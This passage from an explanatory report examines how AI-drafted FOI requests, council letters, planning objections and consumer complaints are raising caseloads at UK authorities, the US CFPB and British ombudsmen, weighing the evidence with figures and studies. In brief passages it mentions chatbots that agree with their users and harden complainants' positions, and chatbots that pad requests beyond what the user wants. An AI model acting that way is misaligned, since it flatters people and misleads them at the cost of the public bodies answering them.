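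The ICO's guidance gave authorities no new reason to refuse requests. Stone King's *AI-generated Freedom of Information Act requests* explains that a request drafted with AI is still valid if it meets the ordinary test in section 8 of the Act, which requires a written request with the applicant's name, an address for the reply and a description of the information. The guidance tries to persuade people to make shorter requests by offering officers wording they can use to ask what a requester means or to suggest a narrower question. In July the ICO followed it with advice for the public on using AI to make a request. mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026) welcomed this advice as a response to a "sudden and disruptive uptick" in contact with authorities.

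Scotland has come closest to measuring AI's share. Appeals to the Scottish Information Commissioner, David Hamilton, rose from 593 to 1,084 in 2025–26, and in one three-month period his office found that 34% were "machine generated". His office's *Commissioner warns of FOI risk following 83% rise in appeals* does not say how staff identified them, so the 34% rests on an unexplained judgement about who or what wrote each appeal.

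If that share had held all year, it would amount to about 370 appeals, or three-quarters of the increase of 491. But Hamilton presumably picked out an unusual quarter, and some of those people would have appealed without a chatbot. He also names other causes, including two well-publicised disputes that had drawn attention to FOI, over an employment tribunal involving NHS Fife and the investigation of former First Minister Nicola Sturgeon, and public awareness of the Act, which had reached 93%. A surge in appeals is not necessarily a sign of bad cases. Of the 301 appeals that ended in a formal decision, 77% went wholly or partly the requester's way, though Hamilton did not publish a separate success rate for the machine-written ones.

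He also described how a chatbot can enlarge a request. Someone asks for help with a simple question, and the chatbot suggests adding related emails, meeting notes and records from earlier years. The person may not particularly want these, but the authority must then look for them.

### Letters to councils

There are far fewer figures on ordinary letters and complaints, because councils do not report them to a national body as they do FOI requests. In *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload*, Thomas (2026) reports that Newport City Council in Wales describes a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing". TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, from the same month, calls the problem an "AI clog". Councils, other public bodies and caseworkers said complaints had grown in number and length with no extra budget to deal with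 them, and many blamed chatbots.

These are impressions, though they come from people who see the letters every day. Staff are probably more reliable about how long the letters are than about why. An officer who receives an eight-page complaint about missed bins cannot know whether its sender would have written one page, or nothing, without AI.

AI-written complaints create extra work for the organisations that receive them, according to *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* by CMS, a law firm that advises such organisations. Staff have to find the actual grievance in a long document, then check the legislation and court cases it cites, some of which do not exist. CMS adds that legal threats written in a chatbot's confident style can make the recipient defensive, so a problem that a phone call might have settled becomes a formal dispute.

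CMS points out that organisations often need not answer every point and can concentrate on the main issues. That should shorten the reply considerably, but it saves less reading time, since someone must still read the eight pages to find those issues. CMS also suggests word limits and structured forms where the rules permit them. It advises against using AI to write the response, partly because an impersonal answer may provoke another complaint.

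### Planning objections

When someone applies for permission to build, neighbours can object, and the council must consider their objections before it decides. AI tools now write objections for residents. The British charity mySociety, which builds websites for dealing with government, calls these tools "adversarial AI planning objection generators" in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*.

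A longer objection carries no extra weight in law and, as with comments to US agencies, a new and relevant fact matters more. A council decides a planning application by its development plan and by "material considerations", which are planning matters such as traffic, loss of daylight or harm to a historic building. The effect on a neighbour's house price does not normally count. A chatbot may help a resident considerably by turning "this will ruin our street" into a specific point about parking or overshadowing.

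Long letters still take council staff longer to read. A court can quash a planning permission if the council ignored a material consideration, so staff cannot safely skip any part of a letter. Elected councillors decide the most disputed applications, so the volume of letters may also matter politically, as it may have done on the South Coast board.

Councils' reports so far mostly concern local plans, which set out where homes and businesses may go for years ahead. According to Local Government Lawyer, Schmitz and colleagues use public consultations on these plans as one of two British examples of institutions being flooded with submissions, which have risen in both volume and complexity. They included a case only if the affected body or a credible observer had already blamed AI, so their collection is good evidence of what planning officers believe but weaker evidence of how much AI has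 contributed to the rise.

### When one answer can serve a hundred people

mySociety accepts that AI will increase demand, but argues that authorities can arrange things so that work does not grow at the same rate. Its example is its own website WhatDoTheyKnow, where people send FOI requests and anyone can read the replies. Once one person has obtained a council's parking contract, the next who wants it can download it. The charity contrasts this with services such as benefit claims, where each decision helps only the claimant, and with planning disputes, where one side's success is the other's failure.

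Publishing records in advance works best for questions that many people ask in the same form. Suppose a council spends three hours answering each request about potholes and would need 30 hours to publish all its repair records, street by street. Publishing would take no more time than answering ten requests, and if a hundred people would have asked, it would save 270 hours. British law supports this by letting an authority refuse to supply information that is already reasonably accessible elsewhere and send a link instead, though it must still reply to anyone who asks. The Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland's *Submission 44* credits routine publication with reducing the need for formal requests in that state.

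Publishing information can save less work when people's questions differ slightly. A citywide total does not answer someone who wants the figures for one street, and chatbots may produce more of these tailored questions. Chatbots could also reduce demand if they searched the published records before offering to draft a request. Hamilton seems to have had something similar in mind when he joked that the real challenge was getting machines to read his guidance.

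Agencies cannot avoid requests for personal records by publishing them, since one person's immigration file cannot be released to the public. Personal information accounted for 74% of Australia's federal requests in 2024–25, so publication could have replaced at most about 11,300 requests. It would have had to replace more than three-quarters of those to offset that year's increase of some 8,700. Several Australian departments favour letting people obtain their own records outside the FOI system. That could reduce the procedural work, although somebody may still have to check the records.

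Published answers also fail to satisfy people who distrust the publisher. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said that her office did not search for individual Australians on social media. The campaign's supporters wanted to see what the office held under their own names, which a general statement could not show.

The charity mySociety does not expect publication to be enough for planning. Each side gains by sending more objections or more support than the other, and an archive of good objections might just give both sides better material. The charity would prefer residents and developers to work out together what everyone can accept, but it gives no example of a council that has tried this and no estimate of the cost.

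Its proposal for MPs' offices is that caseworkers record the causes of the problems constituents write about, so that departments can correct them. If a hundred constituents write about the same kind of late benefit payment, caseworkers still have to chase each payment, but once the department corrects the cause, other people will have no reason to write about it.

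## Consumer complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010, keeps the kind of record that mySociety wants from MPs' offices. People who complain to it about a bank, lender or debt collector choose the product and the problem from a list, so the agency can see which problems are growing. In 2025 it received more than 6.6 million complaints, twice as many as the year before. Its current leaders attribute much of the rise to people misusing the system, some with AI, while consumer groups attribute it to mistakes in credit reports.

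### How a complaint travels

Consumers can complain to the CFPB online, by phone or by post. The CFPB forwards the complaint to the company, within a day in 97% of cases, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The company has 15 calendar days to respond, or up to 60 if it first sends an interim explanation. It sends its response to both the consumer and the CFPB and labels it as monetary relief, non-monetary relief (such as a corrected credit report) or an explanation only. The company can also return the complaint unanswered, for example if it suspects fraud or believes someone sent the complaint without the customer's permission.

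The CFPB publishes some information about the complaints in a database. Unlike an ombudsman, it does not rule on who is right. It acknowledges that the complaint process does not verify what people allege and in practice could not.

Because the CFPB mostly passes complaints on, a doubling of complaints adds much less to its work than a doubling of FOI requests adds to a government department's. By March 2026 only 0.03% of the 2025 complaints were still waiting for the CFPB to act. Most of the extra work falls on credit bureaus, which compile records of people's debts and payments and sell them as credit reports to lenders, landlords and employers. By mid-2025 the three largest, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, were each taking more than 50 days on average to respond, close to the 60-day limit, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025).

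### From 352,000 complaints to 6.6 million

| Year | Complaints received | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 108% |

Complaints almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They grew more slowly over the next two years, when ChatGPT was released and became popular, and later doubled twice.

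Credit reporting accounts for most of the increase. Consumers filed about 5.8 million complaints about it in 2025, 88% of the total, and the CFPB calculates that this was 3,654% more than in 2019. By subtraction, complaints about everything else rose roughly fourfold over the same period, from about 198,000 to 829,000. A chatbot can write about a mortgage as easily as about a credit report, so easier writing alone does not explain why credit reporting complaints grew so much faster than the rest.

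The CFPB's counting method raises the credit reporting figure. One online submission can name up to four companies, and each counts as a separate complaint. Someone who finds a stranger's debt on all three of their credit reports may therefore file four complaints, one against each credit bureau and one against the lender. The form has worked this way since 2017, so it did not start the rise, but the CFPB says people now name more companies per session and come back more often. The number of people complaining must be well below 6.6 million, though the agency does not publish it.

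### Credit repair firms and online advice

Credit repair firms charge customers to get harmful entries removed from their credit reports. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau must investigate an entry that a consumer disputes and delete it if the bureau cannot verify it. Disputing even an accurate entry can therefore get it removed, because the lender may not reply or may have lost the paperwork. The credit bureaus generally treat a complaint forwarded by the CFPB as such a dispute, so these firms can also make the same demand through the government's portal. With a template, each further attempt costs them very little.

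The CFPB described third parties' use of its complaint process in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release. The bureau also mentions people who give credit advice on TikTok and other social media. Some complaints look as if their writers followed a shared script. For example, many people who disputed debts in 2025 demanded the original "wet ink" contract, a phrase that thousands of people are unlikely to have chosen independently.

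AI may matter here mainly because it makes mass-produced complaints harder to recognize. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), the credit bureaus use software that rejects batches of complaints that share phrases and sentences, and the CFPB has acknowledged that complaints drafted with ChatGPT complicate this. The analyst who exposed the template comments in the net neutrality docket also relied on repeated wording. If a credit repair firm has a chatbot reword each letter, the software has less repetition to detect, even if the firm sends no more letters than before.

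The CFPB's language about AI has become stronger. In December 2025 it wrote that language models and AI agents "only further complicate this area". By March 2026 it said that they "empower bad actors to flood the system with duplicative and spurious submissions". Its support for this was that the increases coincided with the new technology, and it gave no count of complaints written or sent by AI. The total of 6.6 million already excludes duplicates that the agency or the companies identified, so duplicates do not explain it.

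Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, nearly 8% of those they received, and another 63,200 because they believed an unauthorised third party was involved. These counts are the closest measure of abuse, but one credit bureau made more than 90% of the fraud returns. People often complain about all three credit bureaus at once, so the other two probably received a similar mix and seldom labelled complaints as fraudulent. The fraud count therefore depends heavily on one company's labelling. The CFPB did not name the company, although its December report noted that Experian was returning more complaints as suspected fraud. The CFPB has since said that companies were using the categories differently.

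### Errors in credit files

Consumer groups say the complaints reflect real mistakes. A letter from Senators Andy Kim and Elizabeth Warren, released in July (Office of Senator Kim, 2026), cites a 2024 Consumer Reports study in which 44% of participants found at least one error in their credit report and 27% found one serious enough to affect their chances of getting credit.

Errors on that scale could lead to millions of complaints even if the credit bureaus had not become less accurate. If the true rate of serious errors were a tenth of what Consumer Reports found, they would still affect about seven million American adults. Easier filing, whether through a chatbot, a video or a paid firm, would lead more of those people to complain.

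The companies' answers also suggest that many complaints have merit. They closed 40% of credit reporting complaints in 2025 with non-monetary relief, usually a change to the person's file. The three big credit bureaus gave such relief 2.1 million times, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Some of these changes will have removed accurate entries that nobody could verify, so not all of them corrected errors. Relief rose by about 60%, but credit reporting complaints more than doubled, so a smaller share apparently succeeded. The newer complaints may have been weaker, or the credit bureaus may have become less willing to make changes.

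Complaints had already nearly doubled in 2024, before the cuts at the CFPB, so the cuts can't have started the rise. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to fire nearly all of the agency's employees, its acting director ordered staff to stop work, and a backlog of 16,000 complaints reportedly built up, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). Weaker supervision may have added to complaints that year if companies took less care over disputes. Enforcement can also prompt complaints, as it did in early 2025, when complaints about bank accounts jumped after the CFPB announced several cases.

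### How much of the text came from AI

Until August 2026, people who complained to the CFPB could let it publish their own account of what happened. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 687,241 of these accounts, dating from January 2022 onwards, to estimate how much of the writing came from AI.

Their method estimates a proportion for a whole collection of texts and does not try to classify any single complaint. They had a language model generate complaints and compared its choice of words with that of people writing before ChatGPT. Any later batch should be a mixture of the two. If *α* is the share of AI text, then for each word

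observed frequency = (1 − *α*) × human frequency + *α* × AI frequency

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences. If it appears in 3% of a new batch, then *α*, the share of sentences written by AI, must be 20%, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. The real method finds the value of *α* that best fits the frequencies of many words at once.

The estimated share of AI text in complaints was 1.5% before ChatGPT's release, which must be an error. It reached 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. When Liang and colleagues tested the method on known mixtures of human and AI text, it overstated the AI share by about two percentage points. Correcting for this puts the August 2024 figure nearer 16%. But the method also misses AI text that a person has heavily edited, so Liang and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound.

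Timing makes it hard to attribute most of the surge to AI drafting. The AI share rose steeply in 2023, then almost levelled off just as complaints began to double each year. If 17.7% of all 3.19 million complaints in 2024 were drafted with AI, they numbered about 564,000. Complaints rose by about 1.53 million that year, so those drafted with AI could account for little more than a third of the increase, even if none of them would have existed without AI. This calculation assumes that unpublished complaints were as likely to be drafted with AI as published ones, which may be wrong if credit repair firms rarely agreed to publication. It also doesn't cover 2025, when AI agents were more capable and complaints doubled again.

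Between January and August 2024, the share of complaints written with AI was highest in Arkansas (29.2%), Missouri (26.9%) and North Dakota (24.8%), and lowest in West Virginia (2.6%), Idaho (3.8%) and Vermont (4.8%). Some of these states had few complaints (North Dakota had 1,025), so chance may explain part of the spread. California and New York, with over 100,000 complaints each, had shares of 17.4% and 16.6%.

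A different group of states complained most in 2025 relative to population, with Georgia first, followed by Florida, Mississippi, Alabama and Louisiana. Georgia sent about 518,000 complaints and California 612,000, although California has almost four times as many people. Chatbots are equally available in both states, so Georgia's lead probably has more to do with local credit problems or with firms that file complaints there.

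AI text was more common in highly urban areas than elsewhere (18.2% against 10.9%). It was also slightly more common in areas where fewer people had degrees (19.9% against 17.4%), and this difference remained when the researchers looked only at cities. Liang and colleagues suggest that chatbots may help people whom companies used to ignore. That is plausible, but the figures describe areas, not individual writers, and a credit repair firm that used AI for customers in poorer districts would produce the same pattern.

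### Whether AI-assisted complaints did better

In a separate study of the same database, Shin and Kim examined whether companies gave relief more often when AI had helped with the complaint. According to *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), they ran more than 820,000 complaints through Winston.ai, a commercial detector that scores the likelihood that AI wrote a text. The share of likely AI complaints rose from almost nothing to about 5% after ChatGPT's release. They counted a complaint as successful if the company reported any relief, whether money or a correction.

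Likely AI-written complaints won relief in 56% of cases, compared with 37% for other complaints, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). The likely AI-written complaints also tended to be more coherent, polite and readable.

The gap of 19 percentage points does not show that better writing won the relief, because people who use ChatGPT may also keep better records, have stronger cases or pursue them harder. They may also complain about different things. In 2025, companies gave some relief in about 40% of credit reporting complaints but only 5% of mortgage complaints, so AI users would get relief more often if more of their complaints were about credit reports, even if their writing made no difference. Policy changes may also explain part of the gap, since almost all the AI complaints date from after 2022, when the credit bureaus had begun answering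 most complaints instead of returning them.

The detector is another source of doubt. Liang and colleagues found an AI share more than three times as high in the same database, though they measured the share of text, while Shin and Kim counted complaints that scored above a threshold. If Winston.ai tended to mistake clear, formal human writing for AI writing, some of the apparent benefit of AI would actually come from people writing well.

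Shin and Kim's experiment avoids the problem of who chooses to use AI by having ChatGPT rewrite real complaints. Participants rated how likely each version was to win compensation, and the average rating rose from 2.8 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. The rewrites were supposed to keep the facts the same, so the wording probably caused the difference. But the experiment measured readers' expectations, and a credit bureau may respond quite differently. The CFPB found that all three bureaus had, in some cases, sent the same or nearly the same reply to more than 1,000 consumers. A more persuasive letter may make little difference to a company that answers in bulk.

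The amount companies pay also differs greatly by subject. In 2025, they reported paying $59.7 million on about 104,000 bank account complaints, an average of $573 each. They reported paying $2.1 million on the 5.8 million credit reporting complaints, or about 36 cents each. People who complain about a credit report generally want a correction that will help them rent a flat or borrow more cheaply.

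### New conditions for filing

In November 2025 the CFPB asked for comments on its complaint form. The credit bureaus' trade association replied on 27 January 2026, asking the agency to require a code sent to a phone, to limit the number of complaints from one internet address or phone number, and to tell consumers to contact a credit bureau first. It also wanted credit bureaus to be able to remove a complaint from the totals if they thought the consumer had not done so.

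Notices added to the CFPB's complaint portal on 4 February tell people to dispute an error with the credit bureau first, and to wait until the dispute has ended or 45 days have passed before complaining. Complainants must then attest that they have done so. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* interprets this requirement as covering only complaints against credit bureaus about inaccurate or incomplete information. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three Credit* objects that everybody sees the warnings, including people with a mortgage problem.

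The CFPB says it is bringing its process into line with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which sets out how to dispute an entry with a credit bureau. Consumer lawyers reply that the Act allows people to use that procedure but does not require it before they complain to a regulator. "It's their right to choose where to complain first," said Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, as quoted in the National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Trump Vought Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Takes Steps to Reduce the Number*. The CFPB's founding statute does not require people to go to a credit bureau first either. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does refer to earlier disputes, but only to define which complaints the CFPB must send to the credit bureaus and the bureaus must review.

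If consumers' accounts are accurate, the rule should exclude few people. In 88% of the credit reporting complaints that companies answered in 2025, consumers said they had first tried to resolve the problem with the company. From 2024 to mid-2025, Experian confirmed an earlier dispute about as often as consumers reported one, but Equifax did so in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. These differences probably have more to do with how the bureaus keep records than with how honest their customers are. The CFPB is now considering letting credit bureaus return complaints when the consumer has not disputed first. If TransUnion did this whenever its records showed no dispute, it could return about 70% of complaints.

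On 24 June the CFPB announced identity checks. People who open an online account must now verify both an email address and a mobile number, and the form emphasizes more strongly that third parties must disclose their involvement. The agency also plans to check postal addresses and may add a category for users who appear to abuse the process, but it announced no new filter for duplicates.

A phone check makes it harder for one operator to open thousands of accounts in strangers' names. It does little against a credit repair firm whose customers will pass on the code, and it does not test whether the complaint is true. Kim and Warren asked how people without a mobile phone or email address would complain, and how housing counsellors and legal aid staff could file for their clients. They also asked what evidence of abuse the CFPB had apart from the rise in volume. The agency has said it is preparing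 guidance for authorised representatives, such as the adult children of elderly parents.

The CFPB has published no estimate of how many false or valid complaints these changes have stopped. The closest figures are in News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026), which covers New York, New Jersey and Connecticut. Over the past year, complaints there rose 29% while the number of consumers who got relief fell 17%, so relief per complaint fell by roughly a third.

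If the new conditions had mainly removed bad complaints, relief per complaint should have risen, but it fell. This does not show that the conditions removed valid complaints, because the same year brought large cuts to the CFPB's funding and enforcement, and the figures include months before the changes. Part of the fall may also come from relabelling, since in June the agency told companies how to use the label "non-monetary relief", which some had been applying more generously than others. To separate false complaints from valid ones, the CFPB would have to check a sample against credit files.

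On 14 August 2026, the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing consumers' own descriptions of their complaints, according to Orrick's *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations* (2026). The agency called the descriptions one-sided and unrepresentative, and said that publishing them needlessly harmed companies' reputations. The change leaves outsiders with less information about complaints. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly*, describes repeatedly using the descriptions to find stories about corporate misconduct.

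The descriptions published before that date remain available in the agency's online FOI reading room. Researchers can therefore still estimate how much AI text was in complaints from 2025, when the total doubled for the second time, and from the first months after the February notices. They will have to ask the CFPB for the text of any later complaints.

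## Ombudsmen for bank customers and tenants in Britain

Unlike the CFPB, which passes complaints on without deciding who is right, an ombudsman investigates and decides, so its records also show what share of complaints had merit. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service handles disputes with banks, insurers and lenders, and has tried to estimate how often people use AI when they write to it. The Housing Ombudsman handles disputes between residents in England and their social landlords, which are mostly councils and housing associations. It publishes detailed figures on its caseload and decisions but no count of complaints written with AI.

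### Free to use, costly to run

A claimant in a British civil court normally pays a fee, must prove the case and may have to pay some of the other side's costs if they lose. A bank customer can instead complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, by web form or phone and without a lawyer, as Lipson explains in an article for the consumer organisation Which?, *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*.

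An investigator then collects evidence from both sides and sends them an initial assessment. If either side rejects it, an ombudsman makes the final decision. The test is what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so a complainant can win without citing any law.

An ombudsman can turn away complaints outside its remit but has to look into the rest, however long or muddled they are. A complainant who loses pays nothing, so only the time and worry involved discourage people from filing, and a chatbot reduces both. Complainants also have little reason to stop arguing after an unfavourable assessment.

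Landlords fund the Housing Ombudsman through an annual charge on every home they own, whether or not anyone complains, and the money ultimately comes from rent. In its *Business Plan 2026-27* (2026), the ombudsman expected each case it decided in 2025–26 to cost £2,220. This is about three times the average compensation it ordered in an upheld case that year, £703, although it also orders repairs and apologies.

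### AI in replies to the Financial Ombudsman

In February 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the Mills Review, the FCA's inquiry into the long-term effects of AI on retail finance, that it estimated AI had probably contributed to as many as 35% of responses to its initial assessments. The estimate came from an early analysis of a small sample. The Service did not give the size of the sample or explain how staff recognised AI text.

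The estimate covers only one stage of a case, after an investigator has given the complainant a reasoned opinion. Anyone who disagrees has to argue against a formal document, and a chatbot is especially useful for that. AI may be less common in first complaints, some of which people make by phone.

Later accounts made the finding sound stronger. In March, the service's chief operating officer, Marc Harris (2026), wrote in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that up to a third of the responses appeared to have been "generated or heavily assisted" by AI, which implies a larger role than "contributed to". Lipson's article then described the sample as "recent complaints", although the service had sampled replies to its own assessments.

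The service sees benefits in AI, which can help people organise their account of events, correct their writing or overcome a language barrier. Harris adds that it can make a significant difference to some vulnerable and neurodivergent customers. A clear, accurate submission also lets the investigator reach the main issue sooner.

Other submissions are far too long, incoherent or full of errors. Some cite laws or past ombudsman decisions that do not exist, and others misquote real regulations. Checking these references takes caseworkers away from other complaints. Much of this legal argument would add little even if correct, because the service decides on the facts and on what is fair. It says it would rather hear about the experience in the customer's own words.

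In some types of case, the service also links heavy use of AI to more entrenched positions, more referrals to an ombudsman for a final decision and mistaken complaints about the service itself, but it gave no figures. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user could well make someone less willing to accept an unfavourable assessment. But people determined to contest every point may also be more likely to use a chatbot, so a higher referral rate among AI users would not show that AI caused the referrals.

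Banks and other financial firms have told the service that they receive similar complaints, which take longer to answer. The service says this is not yet causing them significant operational problems.

### Claims companies and the case fee

Claims management companies and law firms also bring complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service for customers, and may keep up to 30% of any compensation. Some now use AI. The service has received submissions of about 200 pages, with multiple inaccuracies, in reply to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. At two minutes a page, a caseworker would need nearly seven hours to read a 200-page submission. The service calls this especially concerning because customers are paying for the work. It shares information about poor conduct with the regulators of claims companies and solicitors.

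These firms, unlike their customers, now pay to use the service. In April 2025 it began charging them £250 a case after the first ten in a year, reduced to £75 if the complaint succeeds. The refund makes the fee harder on weak complaints than on strong ones. Suppose a firm takes 30% of an award of £1,000 and *p* is the chance of winning. Ignoring its other costs, it gains from bringing the complaint when

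£300 × *p* > £75 × *p* + £250 × (1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above about 53%. With a 40% chance, the firm would expect to earn £120 and pay £180 in fees. With a 70% chance, it would expect to earn £210 and pay about £128. But for a £5,000 award, the break-even chance is only about 15%, so the fee does little to discourage weak complaints about large sums. The fee also gives a firm no reason to write less, because a 200-page reply costs the same as a one-page one.

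The change in total complaints after April 2025 does not reliably show the fee's effect. Complaints about commission on car loans, many of them from professional representatives, had raised the total in 2024–25, and the FCA was preparing a separate compensation scheme for those borrowers. A fair test would compare complaints on other subjects, brought with and without a representative.

### What the Housing Ombudsman counts

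The Housing Ombudsman decided 7,082 cases in 2024–25 according to its *Annual Complaints Review 2024-25*, or 7,008 according to its annual report, as *Housing Today* reported in *Housing Ombudsman case determinations up 30% on last year*. This is probably the source of the higher figure in some accounts, according to which complaints to the Ombudsman have risen from 2,600 to just over 7,000 since 2022. The number of decisions is a poor measure of demand because it depends on how many staff the Ombudsman has as well as on how many people complain.

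The number of cases the Housing Ombudsman accepts for formal investigation is a better measure, and it rose from 2,253 in 2020–21 to more than 13,000 in 2025–26 (Housing Ombudsman, 2026). The Ombudsman normally accepts a case only after the resident has completed both stages of the landlord's complaints procedure. The broadest count also includes enquiries. The Ombudsman closed more than 40,000 enquiries and complaints in 2024–25, 9% more than the year before.

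The Ombudsman decided 8,783 cases in 2025–26, so its queue must have grown by roughly 4,000. It expects to accept 60% more cases in 2026–27, or about 21,000, and plans to decide nearly 20,000, more than twice as many as the year before. It is hiring almost 80 more caseworkers and giving simpler, low-risk cases a shorter investigation. Actual figures for 2026–27 may be hard to interpret, because a security incident at a supplier put the Ombudsman's online complaint form out of use for a time. The Pensions Ombudsman's form was also unavailable for part of 2023, and a rush of complaints followed when it returned.

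### Damp, new duties and chatbots

Most of the growth in accepted cases probably has causes other than AI. The Ombudsman says demand rose by 87% over the latest two years. If that refers to accepted cases, there were about 7,000 in 2023–24, and cases grew by about 46% a year in the three years to 2023–24 and by about 37% a year in the next two. Growth was therefore faster in a period that began well before ChatGPT's release than in the later years, when many more people were using chatbots.

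Housing conditions offer a more direct explanation. Complaints about poor living conditions increased by 474% between 2019–20 and 2024–25, and the Housing Ombudsman (2025) traced 72% of them to poor practice. In 2024–25 the Ombudsman also made 43% more findings about the condition of homes than the year before, but 9% fewer about antisocial behaviour and 4% fewer about rent and service charges. As with American credit reports, easier writing alone does not explain this difference. Part of it may arise because the Ombudsman gives priority to cases that pose a high risk to the resident, many of which concern repairs.

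London also had over twice as many investigations per home as the rest of England in 2025–26. The Housing Ombudsman (2026) links this to overcrowding and ageing buildings. Ten landlords account for 30% of its open cases but own 23% of the homes. Londoners may use chatbots more than other people, but that would not explain why some large landlords have far more cases than others of a similar size.

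Any increase in tenants' complaints since late 2022 could be due to publicity about the danger of mould, chatbots making complaints easier to write, or both. Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old boy, died in 2020 after long exposure to mould in a housing association flat in Rochdale. The coroner gave her findings in November 2022, the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The case also led to Awaab's Law, which since October 2025 has required social landlords to deal with emergency repairs and serious damp and mould within fixed periods. A tenant whose landlord misses a deadline now has a more definite complaint. In 78% of the first decisions to apply the law, landlords could not show that they had met its requirements, and in 7% they had met all of them, according to the Housing Ombudsman's *Awaab's Law insight report* (2026). These cases come only from tenants who complained, so the figures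 do not measure how often landlords in general break the law.

The Ombudsman explained its forecast of 60% growth by citing past increases, higher standards for landlords, the growing number of residents who appeal within the landlord's procedure, and a small one-off effect from changes to its own processes. It did not mention AI, but a forecast based partly on past increases would include any contribution AI had already made to them.

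In the Housing Ombudsman's *Business Plan 2026-27 consultation feedback report* (2026), several of the 67 landlords and landlord staff who responded described a growing number of AI-generated complaints, although the Ombudsman had not asked about AI. They said these complaints took a long time to answer, especially when they cited the wrong legislation or included pages of irrelevant material, and they asked for guidance. The comments are good evidence that landlords receive such complaints, but they give no numbers and come from the organisations that tenants are complaining about.

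*Generative complaints* makes the best argument that something broader is happening. It uses FOI requests to collect three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies, covering subjects from pensions and legal services to the NHS. The numbers vary from month to month, but the trend is upward. Housing problems such as mould cannot explain more complaints about solicitors, so a cause common to many services is plausible. AI could be that cause, since popular chatbots tell people which body to contact and offer to draft the complaint. People may also have become more willing to complain, or have more to complain about. None of these bodies appears to have formally analysed AI's part in the increase, and the evidence remains, in the article's words, "circumstantial and anecdotal".

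### Whether the added complaints are weaker

If chatbots were adding many groundless complaints to the Housing Ombudsman's caseload, landlords should be winning more often. The Ombudsman makes a separate finding on each complaint within a case, and cases averaged about two complaints each in 2024–25. It upholds a complaint if the landlord failed and had not adequately put things right. If the landlord had already done so, the finding is "reasonable redress", which does not count as upheld.

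| Year | Upheld | Landlord failed but made amends | Landlord acted reasonably |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 73% | 10% | 15% |
| 2024–25 | 71% | 13% | 13% |
| 2025–26 | 62% | 20% | 17% |

The upheld share fell by nine percentage points in 2025–26, partly because the Housing Ombudsman changed its method, so the fall may not mean that complaints were weaker. In every full investigation, the Ombudsman now examines how the landlord handled the formal complaint, even if the resident did not raise this. Without the change, the share would have fallen from 68% to 65%.

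Most of the rest of the change is in the middle column. The first two columns together give the share of complaints in which the landlord had failed at some point, which was 83%, 84% and 82% in the three years. The share in which the landlord had acted reasonably rose by four points in 2025–26, but the change of method may account for some of that too. These figures suggest that the added complaints were about as well founded as earlier ones, and that landlords were correcting more of their mistakes before the Ombudsman decided.

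Over a longer period, the Ombudsman also upheld a larger share of repairs complaints while receiving many more cases. New Start reported that the upheld share of complaints about property condition rose from 39% to 54% in 2022–23 and was 73% in each of the next two years. In 2025–26 the Ombudsman still upheld more than 75% of complaints about leaks and about damp and mould.

Some figures suggest that cases are becoming less serious. Findings of severe maladministration, the gravest category, fell from 714 to 470 in 2025–26, and average compensation per upheld case fell from £1,151 in 2023–24 to £947 and then £703. The Ombudsman attributes the improvement to better complaint handling by landlords. Easier filing might produce the same pattern by bringing in people with valid but smaller grievances who previously would not have bothered to complain.

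Decisions also lag behind complaints. The Ombudsman aims to decide half of its cases within six months, and some take more than a year, so its 2025–26 results include many complaints from 2024. Tenants who used a chatbot in 2026 may have weaker or stronger cases, but the results will take time to appear. The figures cover only complaints the Ombudsman investigated, so a tenant who sent a landlord ten pages of irrelevant law and gave up after the reply would add to the landlord's workload without appearing in them.

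### Private tenants and their letting agents

Most private tenants cannot use the Housing Ombudsman, but they can take a complaint about a letting agent to an independent redress scheme. The largest is The Property Ombudsman, which also covers estate agents. It handled nearly 24,000 enquiries and resolved 7,681 disputes in 2025, according to Inside Housing's *The Property Ombudsman's view*.

Letting agents say AI is making tenants' complaints longer and less accurate. Greg Tsuman, a former president of the letting agents' trade body ARLA Propertymark, told the organisation there had been a "spike in complex and intricate complaints", some of them without grounds, according to *Property Reporter*'s *AI complaints are stretching letting agents as spurious claims increase* (2026). His firm now uses AI to summarise long letters before staff reply. *AI fuelling rise in overblown and inaccurate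 tenant complaints, agents warn* (Mortgage Solutions, 2026) quotes Ben Stokes, the trade body's president-elect, as saying AI tools were leading people to "blow small situations out of proportion".

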